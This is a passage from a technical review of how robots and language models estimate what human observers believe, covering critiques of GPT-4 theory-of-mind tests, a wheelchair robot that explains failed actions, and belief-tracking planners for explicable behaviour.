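Verma and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with people's using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which measures the gap between two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The gap was 0.04 between GPT-4's answers and people's, and 0.30 between GPT-4's and the official ones. They conclude that GPT-4 is more in line with people than with the official answers. That is encouraging for using GPT-4 as a proxy for people, since it suggests that GPT-4 departed from the official answers in the same ways people did.

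The statistic can't establish that, though, because it ignores which situation each answer belongs to. Suppose GPT-4 and a typical person each gave the official answer in 14 of the 20 situations. The gap would be 0 even if they went wrong in different ones, in which case they would agree in only 8. (The paper also has the significance levels the wrong way round. With its thresholds of 0.294 for the 5% level and 0.356 for the 1% level, a gap of 0.30 is significant at 5% and not at 1%.)

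Reporting agreement for each situation would have been more informative, but it would still need a baseline. Most people said "yes" in 15 of the 16 yes-or-no situations, so a program that always answered "yes" would match the majority in all but one, even though a robot that relied on that program would never explain anything.

GPT-4's reasons are a more demanding test, because a robot that has to explain itself must identify what puzzles the observer. Participants rated GPT-4's written explanations from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4 or higher for the other three kinds of behaviour but 3.47 for explicability. The lowest rating, 2.4, was for the case where Fetch tucks its arm. GPT-4 called the plan inexplicable, which matched the official answer, but its garbled reason was about picking up a block that was already in the right place and didn't mention tucking. A robot that relied on this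 response would correctly offer an explanation but would explain the wrong thing.

### An observer who cannot read or see

The researchers then changed the situations in ways that should be easy for anyone who keeps the observer's knowledge apart from their own.

In one test, the robot wears a label such as "Not a Legible Agent", and the observer looks at the label but cannot read, so it should make no difference. In the Fetch and rover situations, the label always contradicts the official answer, so a language model that follows it will answer incorrectly. With the label, GPT-4 gave fewer correct answers for all four kinds of behaviour.

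In the other, the researchers added the sentence "The human observer can not see the robot acting in the environment." They also added "Can't say" as an option and counted it as the correct answer. GPT-4 was right in 1 of the 20 situations, while random guessing among the three options would have been right in about seven. It still judged the plan itself, as though the observer had read the prompt.

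Flaws in the prompts may explain some of GPT-4's wrong answers. All four search-and-rescue prompts still say that the observer has a top view of the building. In the port prompts, the observer has sensors or subordinates that report what the robot does. On the grid with movable obstacles, the questions are about the layout, which someone could judge without seeing the robot move. Only the eight Fetch and rover situations have none of these problems. But the flaws can't explain all the errors, because GPT-4 was right only once overall and so got at least seven of those eight wrong.

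It is also a serious failure for a proxy. A nurse whose back is turned hasn't seen the robot take the detour, and a robot that can't account for this will misjudge what needs explaining.

### Asking ten times

In their third test, which they call the conviction test, Verma and colleagues asked the models each question ten times. They reason that a system that really understood the observer would give the same answer every time. GPT-4 kept switching between "yes" and "no", and GPT-3.5-turbo often gave irrelevant answers.

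These results come from a temperature of 2, the highest setting available, and the switching between answers is mostly a product of that setting. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. The program raises each word's probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 2, the program takes square roots, so odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "yes" shrink to 3 to 1, and a 90% chance of "yes" becomes 75%. The chance of ten "yes" answers in a row falls from 35% to 6%. Unlikely words also become more likely, which probably accounts for some of the irrelevant answers. The researchers also ran the test at 0 and 1, which are closer to the settings anyone would use for a proxy.

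It's also questionable whether a proxy for people in general should be perfectly consistent, since the participants weren't unanimous about any of the 20 situations. If 14 people in 20 accept Fetch's tucking, a proxy that answers "yes" 70% of the time represents them better than one that always answers "yes". But this variation is useful only if it reflects disagreement among people, and random sampling at a high temperature doesn't ensure that.

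### The blurred robot

Verma and colleagues had not yet tested the altered situations on people, so they filmed a real Fetch robot picking up a block and moving left, and showed the video to 20 new participants along with the written description. In one version, the robot had a label printed too small to read. In another, they blurred the robot.

| Version | Correct answer | People who gave it | GPT-4 with vision |
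|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | Yes, legible | 18 of 20 | Correct |
| Unreadable label | Yes, legible | 17 of 20 | Correct |
| Blurred robot | Can't say | 15 of 20 | Incorrect |

The version of GPT-4 that accepts images received four sets of still frames from the video, each with different spacing between frames. When the robot was blurred, the model judged the plan legible for three sets and not legible for the fourth. For the same three sets, it also answered that it could not see the robot clearly. This is the fairest comparison in the study because people and the model had the same blurred view. It supports the researchers' diagnosis that the model did not connect what an observer can see with what the observer can conclude.

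The comparison covers only one of 20 situations, though. The participants also had an easier task than a proxy would, because they could report their own blurred view rather than imagine someone else's.

### How much the failures prove

Verma and colleagues conclude that the apparent theory of mind in language models is an illusion. They mention earlier work in which one wrong answer on such altered questions is enough to dismiss the ability. That standard is too strict, since 5 of the 20 people in the video study gave a wrong answer about a robot they couldn't see. For a robot, the proxy's error rate and how it compares with the alternatives matter more.

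Twenty situations, only five for each kind of behaviour, are too few to measure an error rate precisely. Some also contain errors. In one, the rover takes three steps to the right from column 1 and ends up in column 3 rather than column 4. Still, one correct answer in 20 is low enough to show that the 2023 version of GPT-4 was unsafe to use as a proxy for an observer who might have missed something. The study is much weaker evidence that language models in general lack the ability.

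### Newer models

The 2026 studies of theory of mind in language models don't repeat the 20 robot situations. The nearest thing to a retest is *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* by de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), who wrote new stories based on changes that had made GPT-3 fail and gave them to models that reason in writing before they answer. Anthropic's Claude got full marks on 10 of 14 questions. With its reasoning turned off, it earned only half of the available points.

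One of these stories resembles the label test. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label, and corrected itself only when asked why. With reasoning on, it got full marks on all questions of this kind.

Every model did badly on two types of change. In a story with one of these changes, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. De Haan and colleagues think it is obvious to anyone who pictures the room where Adu will look, presumably because Adu would see the flower on coming home. Claude called the story a classic false-belief test and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. It treated an observer who could see the flower as if they didn't know where it was. GPT-4 had made a different mistake, treating an observer who couldn't see as if they knew everything.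 Both models misjudged what someone could see from where they stood, which is a basic thing for a robot's proxy to get right.

A larger test required models to act on such knowledge. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models and people to produce certain beliefs in fictional characters by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For instance, a player who wants Liam to believe that a file is still in the office has to get him out before moving it. This requires keeping track of who was present for what, which GPT-4 failed to do in 2023. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants.

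However, GPT-5's success rate varied more with the story than people's did. The tasks were the same in a hospital, a hotel, a military base, a government building and a wedding reception, but the standard deviation of the success rate across these settings was about 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 1 for people. The characters were also simpler than real observers, because they believed exactly what they had witnessed. A real nurse, by contrast, who comes back to find the robot on the far side of the ward will draw conclusions about how it got there.

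Success on a single kind of task can also be misleading. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o reasoned about people in the same way when only the story changed. In one version, a character chooses between a nearby box of fruit and a basket 50 steps away. In the other, the character chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Each version has 243 cases, covering every combination of what the character likes, what they believe is on offer and what is really there.

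In both versions, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a model of a rational person who weighs beliefs, wishes and effort. But its predictions for matching cases in the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, while Muchovej and colleagues expected one close to 1. People might not reach 1 either, since waiting 85 minutes is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps. The study didn't measure how consistent people are.

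The researchers' other finding is harder to explain away. They asked GPT-4o what a character who took a certain action must believe or want, and found that it often didn't predict the same action from those beliefs and desires. A robot has to both predict whether a nurse with a given belief will be puzzled and infer a puzzled nurse's belief. If these inferences are inconsistent, the robot may try to correct a belief that would never have caused the puzzlement. The researchers ran these tests in November 2024 and leave open whether later models do better.

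### Many copies of one person

A proxy that reasons well can still misrepresent people by being too uniform. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and language models play games that reward anticipating the opponent. In one, an employee decides whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to inspect. Playing as the employee, 67 people and 100 copies of GPT-5 each completed 150 rounds against the same program.

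On average, GPT-5 chose to work about as often as people did (34.3% of rounds, compared with 33.6%), and its earnings weren't significantly different from theirs. In a second game, a form of rock-paper-scissors against increasingly sophisticated opponents, GPT-5 scored higher than people at every level.

Sohail and colleagues also looked at the individuals behind the averages. They described each employee in the first game by two numbers: how quickly they adjusted to the employer's choices, and how much they allowed for the effect of their own choices on the employer. Among people, these numbers predicted who changed tactics most and who earned most. The researchers consider the same analysis uninformative for the language models because the copies of each model differed so little from one another.

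The experiment's setup caused some of this uniformity. All copies of a model received the same prompt, and most models ran at a temperature of 0, which removes nearly all randomness, though GPT-5 ran at 1. The result shows that running one model a hundred times doesn't reproduce the variety of a hundred people, but it doesn't rule out that language models can imitate different people. Giving each copy a personality may not be enough, since recent models that answered questions about household robots under assigned personalities still varied less than people.

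The missing variety matters for a robot because the people who need an explanation are often a minority. A proxy that always predicts observers will accept Fetch's tucking is right about the 14 participants who did and wrong about the six who didn't. A robot that follows this proxy never explains the tucking to anyone. To do better, the robot needs information about the particular person it is dealing with, but the proxy in the 2024 study receives only a description of the scene.

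### Reasoning in separate steps

Some recent systems use a language model for only part of the reasoning and draw the rest of their evidence from a person's actions. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) applies this approach to someone choosing a restaurant. The person walks past an open Chinese restaurant to where they can see whether the Japanese one is open. It is closed, so they turn back and eat Chinese food. The natural conclusion is that they like Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican, which was also available.

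GPT-4o first proposes possible preferences, 20 in this case. For each one, it estimates how likely a person with that preference would be to make each move. An ordinary program then applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the probability of each preference by the estimated likelihood of the move the person made, then rescaling the results to sum to one. After the last move, the correct preference had a probability of 48.4%. When Gelpí and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the probabilities directly, it gave that preference 1.2%, and prompting it to reason step by step raised this only to 11.9%. The method also avoids the mismatch that Muchovej and colleagues found, because the program calculates the person's preferences from GPT-4o's predictions instead of asking for them separately.

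*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar division of labour on a real robot arm. A person and the robot build a structure from coloured blocks. Each has a picture of how it should look from their own side and can't see the other's picture. For every picture the person might have, a language model predicts what the person would do next, and the robot compares these predictions with the person's actual moves. The pairs needed 5.2 steps on average, compared with 6.4 without this inference. The study had five participants, all graduate students, so the difference is only suggestive.

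Both systems infer what a person wants, which is part of M^H. The same steps could estimate M^R_h if the candidates were beliefs about the robot. Suppose the robot in the hospital corridor considers it equally likely that the nurse does and doesn't know about its arm. A language model estimates that a nurse who doesn't know would try to stop the detour 60% of the time, and one who does know 10% of the time. If the nurse tries to stop it, the odds become 6 to 1, and the probability that the nurse doesn't know about the arm rises from 50% to 86%. The language model would still supply the general knowledge of how people react, so errors in its two estimates would affect the result, but the result would now also depend on what this nurse did.

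## Inferring the mismatch from a user's question: a wheelchair robot

When a nurse steps in front of a robot, the robot has to guess what is wrong, but a question gives it more specific information. Someone who asks "Why can you not grasp the greenish cup?" evidently thinks that the robot knows what a cup is, has seen this one, and has learned to grasp, and that nothing is stopping it now. If the robot isn't offering to grasp the cup, at least one of those beliefs is probably mistaken, and the robot can check each of them against its own records.

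The system in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* does this for a wheelchair with a robot arm, meant for people with severe motor impairments. The user steers the arm with a joystick. When the arm comes near an object, the robot offers the actions it can perform there and helps complete the one the user selects.

This robot has no stored version of M^R_h. A language model compares the user's question with the robot's records and infers which of the user's beliefs doesn't match them. Unlike the proxies for human observers, this method uses a real user's words. The user also asks the questions, whereas the rescue robot chose its questions from a designer's list of doubts.

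### Five kinds of mismatch

M^R has three parts here. An object database lists the kinds of object the robot can recognise. A world model lists the particular objects the robot has located and facts such as whether the microwave is open. An action model lists the actions available now, the blocked actions, and the unmet preconditions of each blocked action.

The researchers distinguish five kinds of mismatch, and they put one question of each kind to the real robot.

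| Kind of mismatch | What the user assumes | What the robot's records show | Question to the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object unknown | The robot knows this kind of object | It is not in the object database | Why can't you pick up the pineapple? (a toy) |
| Object not seen | The robot has located this object | The database includes it, but the world model does not | Why can't you pick up the mug? |
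| Action unknown | The robot can do this with such an object | The robot has never learned the action | Why can't you cut the apple? |
| Action currently blocked | The robot can do this now | A precondition does not hold yet | Why can't you pick up the thermos? (the gripper was holding the mug) |
| No real mismatch | Something is stopping the robot | The action is available | Why can't you pick up the mug now? (the robot had located it by then) |

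The last name is slightly misleading, because a user who thinks the robot can't pick up a mug when it can is also wrong about the robot. In that case, though, the robot only has to tell them it can.

### Following the greenish cup

The language model first extracts the action and the object from the question, including any adjective. Here it finds "grasp" and "greenish cup". The program then goes through four steps in order, stopping at the first one that accounts for the problem.

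1. **Object database.** The language model looks for anything similar to a greenish cup and finds an entry called green_mug. Without a match, the robot would reply that it doesn't know the object.
2. **Available actions.** The program checks whether the robot can grasp the green mug right now. It can't. If it could, the robot would reply that grasping should work.
3. **World model.** The program checks whether the robot has located a green mug. It hasn't, so the search ends here, and the robot explains that the mug is not among the objects it has found.
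4. **Blocked actions.** If the mug had been there, the program would have looked for grasping among the blocked actions. If it was on that list, the robot would name the missing precondition, such as an empty gripper. If it wasn't, the robot would reply that it has not learned to do this.

The language model helps mainly by connecting the user's words to the robot's labels, since an ordinary text search would not match "greenish cup" to green_mug. The model can do this only if the labels are meaningful English. If the robot had stored the mug as object_blob, the first step would have failed.

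Because the search stops at the first explanation, the user may hear about a minor obstacle before a decisive one. Suppose no apple is in view and someone asks why the robot can't cut an apple. The search stops at the third step, and the robot replies that it hasn't located an apple. The user fetches one and asks again. Only then does the search reach the fourth step, and the user learns that the robot can't cut anything.

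The program also reaches "action unknown" purely by elimination, so if the language model misses an entry in the list of blocked actions, the robot will report that it never learned an action it performs every day.

This procedure is simpler than the 2017 form of model reconciliation because the explanation only has to account for one missing action, not a whole plan. If the nurse in the hospital corridor asked why the robot was turning left, the four steps would not produce an answer. The researchers leave explanations of why a plan is optimal, and mismatches about goals, to later work.

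### When the robot is wrong

Most methods for explaining a plan treat M^R as correct, so only the person's beliefs need to change. But a robot that relies on cameras in a kitchen can easily be wrong about what is in front of it. Suppose it won't open a closed drawer because its world model lists the drawer as open. If the robot explains this, the user's picture of the robot becomes accurate, and the remaining error is in M^R, which the user is then in a good position to fix.

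The user can therefore accept each explanation or object to it, for example by saying "But the drawer is actually closed!" What happens next depends on the kind of mismatch.

If the robot has not located an object, such as the greenish cup, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, searches the camera image for it. If the model finds the cup, it suggests a wheelchair movement that would give the robot's usual recognition software a better view. If the model doesn't find the cup, or the movement doesn't help, the system adds the cup to the world model based on what the user said. The user then drives the arm to the cup to show where it is.

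If an action is blocked and the user objects, the language model translates the objection into a fact the planner can use. For example, "But the microwave is open!" changes the microwave's entry from closed to open, and the program recalculates which actions are available.

Users can't repair the other gaps this way. Teaching the robot a new object or skill often takes an expert, so the researchers left that out.

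The system always ends up accepting the user's version. That is reasonable for a cup on the table, which the user can probably see better than the robot can. It is riskier for the microwave, because the system overwrites the entry without checking the camera picture. If the user wrongly believes the door is open, the robot could offer to put a cup into a closed microwave. However, the user is steering the arm and would have a chance to notice before it hit the door.

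### Tests on the robot and its digital twin

The real robot answered all five questions in the table correctly. In a second sequence, it did not at first offer to grasp a greenish cup or a thermos, but after the experimenters corrected it, it offered and carried out both actions. This shows that the parts work together on a real machine. But the experimenters gave the commands themselves, knowing what the robot's records contained and what form of question the system expected.

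For a larger test, the researchers used a digital twin, a simulation with the same world and action models as the real robot. They prepared 40 situations, each with a photograph, a matching world model, a user's question and sometimes a follow-up objection. They ran each situation three times.

| Test | Situations | Runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain that the robot has not located an object | 13 | 39 | 100% |
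| Explain which precondition is missing | 11 | 33 | 78.79% |
| The same, with a dictionary of unusual labels | 11 | 33 | 92.42% |
| Suggest how to recover when the robot has not located an object | 16 | 48 | 78.12% |

These samples are small, and three runs of one situation are not three independent tests. A system that failed in one situation out of five would still get all 13 right about 5% of the time. The first test also included only objects that the robot had not located, so a program that always gave that explanation would have done well too. A useful further test would measure how often the system gives that explanation when the robot has located the object. The tests on the digital twin did not include unknown objects, unknown actions or questions with no real mismatch, so the evidence for each of those is a single question to the real robot.

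One of the researchers and a language model each scored the answers, and the accuracy is the average of their scores. Using the language model was supposed to guard against the researcher's bias, but the same model had produced the answers. The two sets of scores were close, so the human scores alone would have given similar results.

Many errors came from the labels. The robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet as "ikea_bagganas", after the product, and the language model sometimes took this for an Ikea bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised accuracy on missing preconditions by almost 14 percentage points. Adjectives also caused errors. In an early trial, the language model concluded that the greenish mug was present because the world model contained a green apple. Such a mistake makes the search skip the correct explanation and return a wrong one. Most of the failed recovery suggestions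 proposed an unhelpful movement of the wheelchair.

The language model was Mistral-Small-3.2, a fairly small open model from 2025 that ran on a workstation beside the robot. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes of all three kinds, though it would still lack the information to interpret a laboratory's arbitrary labels.

The researchers also gave the same model the photographs and questions without the robot's records, and it did considerably worse on every test. An earlier version of the system gives an idea of the gap. Besch (2024), in *A Model Reconciliation Approach for Collaborative Recovery Behavior in Explainable Shared Control*, reported these accuracies:

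| Test of the earlier version | With the robot's records | Camera images only |
|---|---|---|
| Object not located | 100% | 60% |
| Wrong belief about the state of the world | 100% | 0% |
| Recovery suggestion | 56.25% | 25% |

The zero makes sense because a photograph of an open microwave doesn't show that the robot has recorded it as closed. For the same reason, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* that a language model without access to a robot's logs may make up an answer.

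### A dialogue around a formal planning model

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* describes a more ambitious design. The robot keeps a formal planning model of the task in PDDL and sets of facts, and a language model updates them as the robot and the person talk. The person can start the conversation by interrupting, and the robot can start it when the person does something unexpected, which the wheelchair robot has no way to do. A formal model of the whole task should also let a planner replan after each correction, whereas the wheelchair system only updates which individual actions are available.

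This design has no human-subject results. No later paper seems to have reported the planned experiment, which centers on preparing a dinner party. The wheelchair system also hasn't had a user study, so it is unknown whether either approach helps people understand a robot.

### What a question leaves out

A question gives the wheelchair robot only a very narrow estimate of what the user believes. From the exchange about the greenish cup, the robot learns that the user expected it to see a cup, but not whether the user thinks it can pour hot tea safely. Even the belief behind the question can be ambiguous, because the user may already know that the robot hasn't located the cup and be asking why.

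Users also have to notice a problem before they can ask about it. A wheelchair user notices quickly, because they bring the arm to the cup and the robot doesn't offer to grasp it. But if a household robot works while its owner is out, the owner might believe for months that it checks the stove and never have a reason to ask.

Many questions people have for robots don't begin with "why can't you". Wachowiak and colleagues had 100 people watch videos and read short reports of household robots at work, and collected 1,893 questions that participants would want the robots to answer. The most common were about how the robot carried out the task (21.4%), what it was capable of (12.6%) and how well it had done (10.7%). Participants rated why-questions second-lowest in importance among the 12 categories. But the videos mostly showed robots succeeding, so viewers had little reason to ask why a robot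 couldn't do something, unlike a wheelchair user who can't get at a cup.

The four-step search could handle some of these other questions with small changes. The robot could answer "Can you cut an apple?" from the same records, but the question reveals less about M^R_h, because someone who asks it may not have expected either answer. The records contain no answer to "What will you do if you drop the cup?", and participants ranked questions about how a robot would handle difficult situations among the most important.

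A small field study suggests that users may care more about correcting the robot than about understanding it. In *When to Explain* (Love, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026), eight people with an average age of 82 tried out a robot that fetched objects in their homes. When it failed, they wanted to know the cause so that they could do something about it. One wanted the robot to say when there had been an obstacle, and would then go and see what it was. By that standard, a suggestion to move the wheelchair is a better answer than "the mug is not part of my world representation". Participants were not eager to take the robot's perspective, and some preferred to tell it where things were.

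Their preferences weren't stable, though. In later discussions with six of the eight, one group of three enjoyed longer explanations as company. The other group would rather have had none, even after a failure, so they might not want to talk with the wheelchair about a cup at all.

The option to object helps only if the user can tell that the robot's records are wrong. A user who can't see whether the microwave door is open has no reason to doubt the robot when it wrongly reports that the door is closed, and will probably accept the explanation. The records can also be correct but incomplete. The action model covers an action's listed preconditions, but the researchers have not yet dealt with actions that are possible in theory but fail in practice. If the cup is just out of reach, the robot may reply that grasping it should work. If the user objects, the robot will treat the objection in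 the recovery stage as a sign that it hasn't located the cup, and will search the camera image for it.

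## Tracking beliefs that change: observed actions and dialogue

When the wheelchair robot explains that it hasn't located a cup, its user learns something about it. The robot doesn't record what the user learned, so it handles the next question as if it were the first. Most other methods do store an estimate of M^R_h, but they treat the person's beliefs as fixed while the robot acts. The robot that inferred its supervisor's type from labels also assumed that the type would not change. But many of Thellman and Ziemke's viewers changed what they expected of a robot's eyesight after a single trial.

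To track a person's beliefs, a robot needs a rule for how each action or message changes them. It can also use the rule to predict what people will believe when they see each step of a plan, and choose a plan on that basis.

### A detour that prepares people for the next one

Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this active explicable planning. In their example, a robot has to collect four valuables (A, B, C and D) from a burning building. The robot is sensitive to heat, so it avoids long corridors near the fire. Its supervisor doesn't know this and expects it to take the shortest route, which collects D, C, A and B in that order.

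The robot's most efficient plan is C, D, A, B. It avoids the long corridor at the start but later takes a short passage past the fire to reach A. That would confuse a supervisor who had just concluded that the robot avoids fire. The active plan is C, D, B, A, which goes round the fire to B. It is slightly less efficient, but by then the robot's first move has prepared the supervisor for the detour.

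The planner predicts the supervisor's beliefs with a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that repeats at every time step. In this one, the supervisor's belief after an action depends on the previous belief and on a temporary model, which is the supervisor's best explanation of the action they have just seen. The update has two parts:

1. For each candidate model k, the program computes P(k | a), the probability that k explains the observed action a. This is high if a robot with model k would probably take that action now. Plans that cost more than the best one in k count for less.
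2. It combines the temporary model with the earlier belief b to get the new belief b′:

b′(m) = Σ b(m′) P(k | a) P(m | m′, k).

The sum runs over every earlier belief m′ and every temporary model k. The last factor is the probability that someone now believes m, given that they believed m′ and their best explanation of the action is k.

Suppose there are two candidate models, equally likely as explanations before the robot acts, and the supervisor sees the robot collect C first. If the explanation contradicts the supervisor's earlier belief, the supervisor adopts the explanation 80% of the time and keeps the earlier belief the other 20%.

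| Candidate model | Belief before | Chance of collecting C first | Explains the action | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat doesn't matter to the robot | 80% | 20% | 18% | 31% |
| The robot avoids fire | 20% | 90% | 82% | 69% |

The second row comes from 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82 and then 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.69.

The active explicability of a plan is the average, over its steps, of the probability that the person expects that step, given what they believe by then. The planner looks for a plan with high active explicability and low cost. Leaving out the trip to D, suppose that someone who thinks the robot avoids fire expects it to go to B next with probability 0.9, and someone who thinks heat doesn't matter expects A with probability 0.9. If the supervisor's belief that the robot avoids fire had stayed at 20%, the probability that they expect B would be only 26%, and the passage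 to A would be the more explicable choice. After the update, that probability is 66%, so the planner selects the detour to B if the extra cost is small enough.

The result depends heavily on how readily the supervisor adopts a new explanation. If this readiness is set to 30% instead of 80%, belief in the second model rises only to 39%, and the supervisor still probably expects A. The formula requires this value, but Hanni and Zhang do not give the one they used.

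### The taxi study

Hanni and Zhang first tested the update on BlocksWorld problems with 16 candidate models and no human observers. Over ten problems, the probability of the robot's true model rose gradually from 1 in 16, even when they added noise to the observations. They also compared plans on four problems. The active plan had the same cost as the lowest-cost plan on all four and the same score on three, so this test provides little evidence about the trade-off.

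They then showed 60 people a taxi's schedule, one guest at a time. The taxi had to take four of eight guests to a convention centre, and distant guests paid double. The researchers told participants that it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, and that the taxi had current traffic information. In fact, traffic was heavy. Each participant saw one of three schedules and, after every pick-up, reported what they thought about the traffic.

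| Schedule | Guests (distant ones are A, B, G and H) | Payoff | Active explicability | What participants concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest payoff | G, C, B, F | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed |
| Explicable | G, B, A, H | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light traffic |
| Active explicable | G, C, D, E | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy traffic |

The explicable schedule lost money and reinforced participants' mistaken belief, because a taxi that keeps collecting distant guests looks like one in light traffic. The active schedule gave up some of the payoff but led participants to the right conclusion. This is good evidence that people revise their beliefs partway through a plan.

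It is weaker evidence that the active schedule looked natural to participants. The explicability scores come from the planner's own formula, and participants did not rate whether each pick-up surprised them. They found the active schedule less demanding to follow than the highest-payoff one (p = 0.016), but its advantage over the explicable one was less certain (p = 0.064). They were also asked about traffic after every pick-up, which may have encouraged them to look for a reason behind each choice.

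### Reading one person's ratings

A robot could try to learn how each person responds instead of assuming one value for everybody. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, do this for conversations in which a person and an AI system exchange arguments. Their method, Persona, keeps a probability for each model the person might hold. The person rates how confident they are in every argument, including their own, and the program converts the rating into a probability p that the person thinks the argument is true. It then rescales the models that fit the argument so that they add up to p, and the others so that they add up to 1 − p:

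- if model m fits the argument, P′(m) = p × P(m) / (total for the models that fit);
- if it doesn't, P′(m) = (1 − p) × P(m) / (total for the models that don't).

The paper's example starts with eight equally likely models, two of which fit the system's first argument. With p = 0.67, those two rise from 0.125 to about 0.335 each, and the other six fall to 0.055 each. The person then replies with a counterargument that fits two different models, with p = 0.9. Those two rise to 0.45 each, and the first two drop to 0.038 each.

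The second pair would have reached 0.45 no matter how convincing the first argument was, as long as it fell short of certainty. Earlier arguments affect only how the probability is divided within each group. This makes sense if people's ratings already take into account everything they have heard.

Two personal parameters control how ratings become probabilities. The first, s, is the rating someone gives to an argument they think is equally likely to be true or false. The second, r, makes the program treat moderate ratings as stronger opinions. A rating of 0.6 becomes a probability of 0.6 if s = 0.5 and r = 1, and 0.79 if r = 3. For someone who rates generously, with s = 0.7 and r = 1, the same rating becomes 0.43, so it counts slightly against the argument. Persona therefore learns how to interpret a person's ratings, which affects how far its estimate moves, but it doesn't directly measure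 how readily the person changes their mind.

Tang and colleagues tested Persona on 184 people who discussed a fictional venue for a company event with an AI assistant. In each of four or five rounds, participants rated the assistant's argument, chose one of three counterarguments, and ranked four views of the venue by how well each matched their own. For each person, the program tried 72 combinations of s and r, kept the one that best reproduced that person's earlier rankings, and used it to predict the next ranking.

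The researchers scored predictions with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical. With four items, a correlation above 0.75 means the prediction was exactly right or had one neighbouring pair swapped. A random ranking would do that well 17% of the time.

| Share of predictions above 0.75 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 38% | 39% | 41% | 47% |
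| Same s and r for everyone | 35% | 36% | 34% | 45% |
| Ratings used directly as probabilities | 33% | 35% | 38% | 45% |
| Hunter's basic method | 26% | 25% | 25% | 34% |
| Hunter's extended method | 25% | 27% | 36% | 36% |

The last two rows are earlier methods that rule out every model that conflicts with the latest argument. Persona clearly beat both, which suggests that a tracker should allow for people being only partly convinced. Personalisation itself added less, with a statistically significant improvement in rounds 2 to 4 but not in round 5. When predicting how participants would rank the arguments instead of the views, Persona did no better than the version that used ratings directly.

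Even at its best, Persona missed the 0.75 mark for more than half of the participants. Participants ranked the four views after every round, but the study didn't compare Persona with a program that predicts each person will repeat their last ranking. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much Persona learned about changes in belief. The beliefs were also about a venue, so to use the method for M^R_h, a robot would need people to rate its statements about itself. A program would also have to translate the conversation into logic, which Tang and colleagues leave to later work. The language-model dialogue system proposed in 2025 would do that translation, but it hasn't been tested.

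### Choosing between telling and showing

A planner that predicts changes in belief can treat speaking as another action. In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) build a planning problem with two versions of each fact, one for what is true and one for what the person believes. Separate switches record which parts of the robot's model, M^R, the person has learned. An explanation turns a switch on or off, and a physical action can change both the world and the person's beliefs. The robot can take an action only if it is possible in M^R and the person believes it is possible.

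In their rescue example, the commander wrongly believes that a passage on the robot's best route is blocked, that a shortcut near the goal is clear, and that a door is locked. Most actions cost 10, and going through the door costs 20. The robot's choice depends on the cost of a message:

- If a message costs 1, the robot takes its best route, which costs 80, and sends two messages, one about the passage and one about the shortcut. The total is 82.
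- If a message costs 100, that plan would cost 280. The robot goes through the door instead, which costs 100, and sends only the message about the shortcut. The total is 200.

The second plan needs no message about the door because the commander sees it open. Model reconciliation as defined in 2017 could not produce this plan, because it only explained a plan the robot had already chosen.

Treating explanations as actions also lets ordinary planning software do the search. Across five standard domains, the new method solved 39 of 75 problems within the time limit, compared with 22 for an earlier method that searched through possible human models. Sreedharan and colleagues did not run a new user study. They assume the robot already knows the person's initial beliefs, and someone still has to specify what people will infer from an action. They recommend keeping these inferences simple, so that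 the robot doesn't rely on an observer to reason back through an entire plan.

The commander in this example watches everything the robot does. Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024), in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*, consider a person who leaves and comes back. The person and a robot have to put cubes into two boxes, with cubes from different tables in different boxes. While the person is away fetching a white cube from another table, the robot puts a red cube into box 1.

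The planner lists where the person might think the red cube is, which could be on the table, in the robot's gripper, in box 1 or in box 2. When the person returns and sees that the cube is neither on the table nor in the gripper, the planner removes those two possibilities. If the boxes are transparent, the person can see which one holds the cube. If they are opaque, the person doesn't know where to put the white cube, so the robot can say that box 2 is empty or wait for the person to ask.

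With a third cube, the robot has another option. It can hold a yellow cube from the first table until the person returns and then put it into box 1. Because cubes from the same table belong together, the person can work out where the red one is without the robot saying anything.

Tracking all these possibilities takes a lot of computation. Planning took about 14 seconds for two cubes and up to two unseen robot actions, but about three and a half hours for three cubes and up to four unseen actions. The planner assumes that the person knows what the robot can do and is wrong only about what has happened. Shekhar and colleagues had tested an earlier system with users but were still evaluating this one.

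### Do people update as the models assume?

Both planners assume that the person learns exactly what a message or action is meant to convey. *GOMA* (2024), a related system for cooperative robots, explicitly assumes that when the robot shares a piece of knowledge, the person's belief changes to match.

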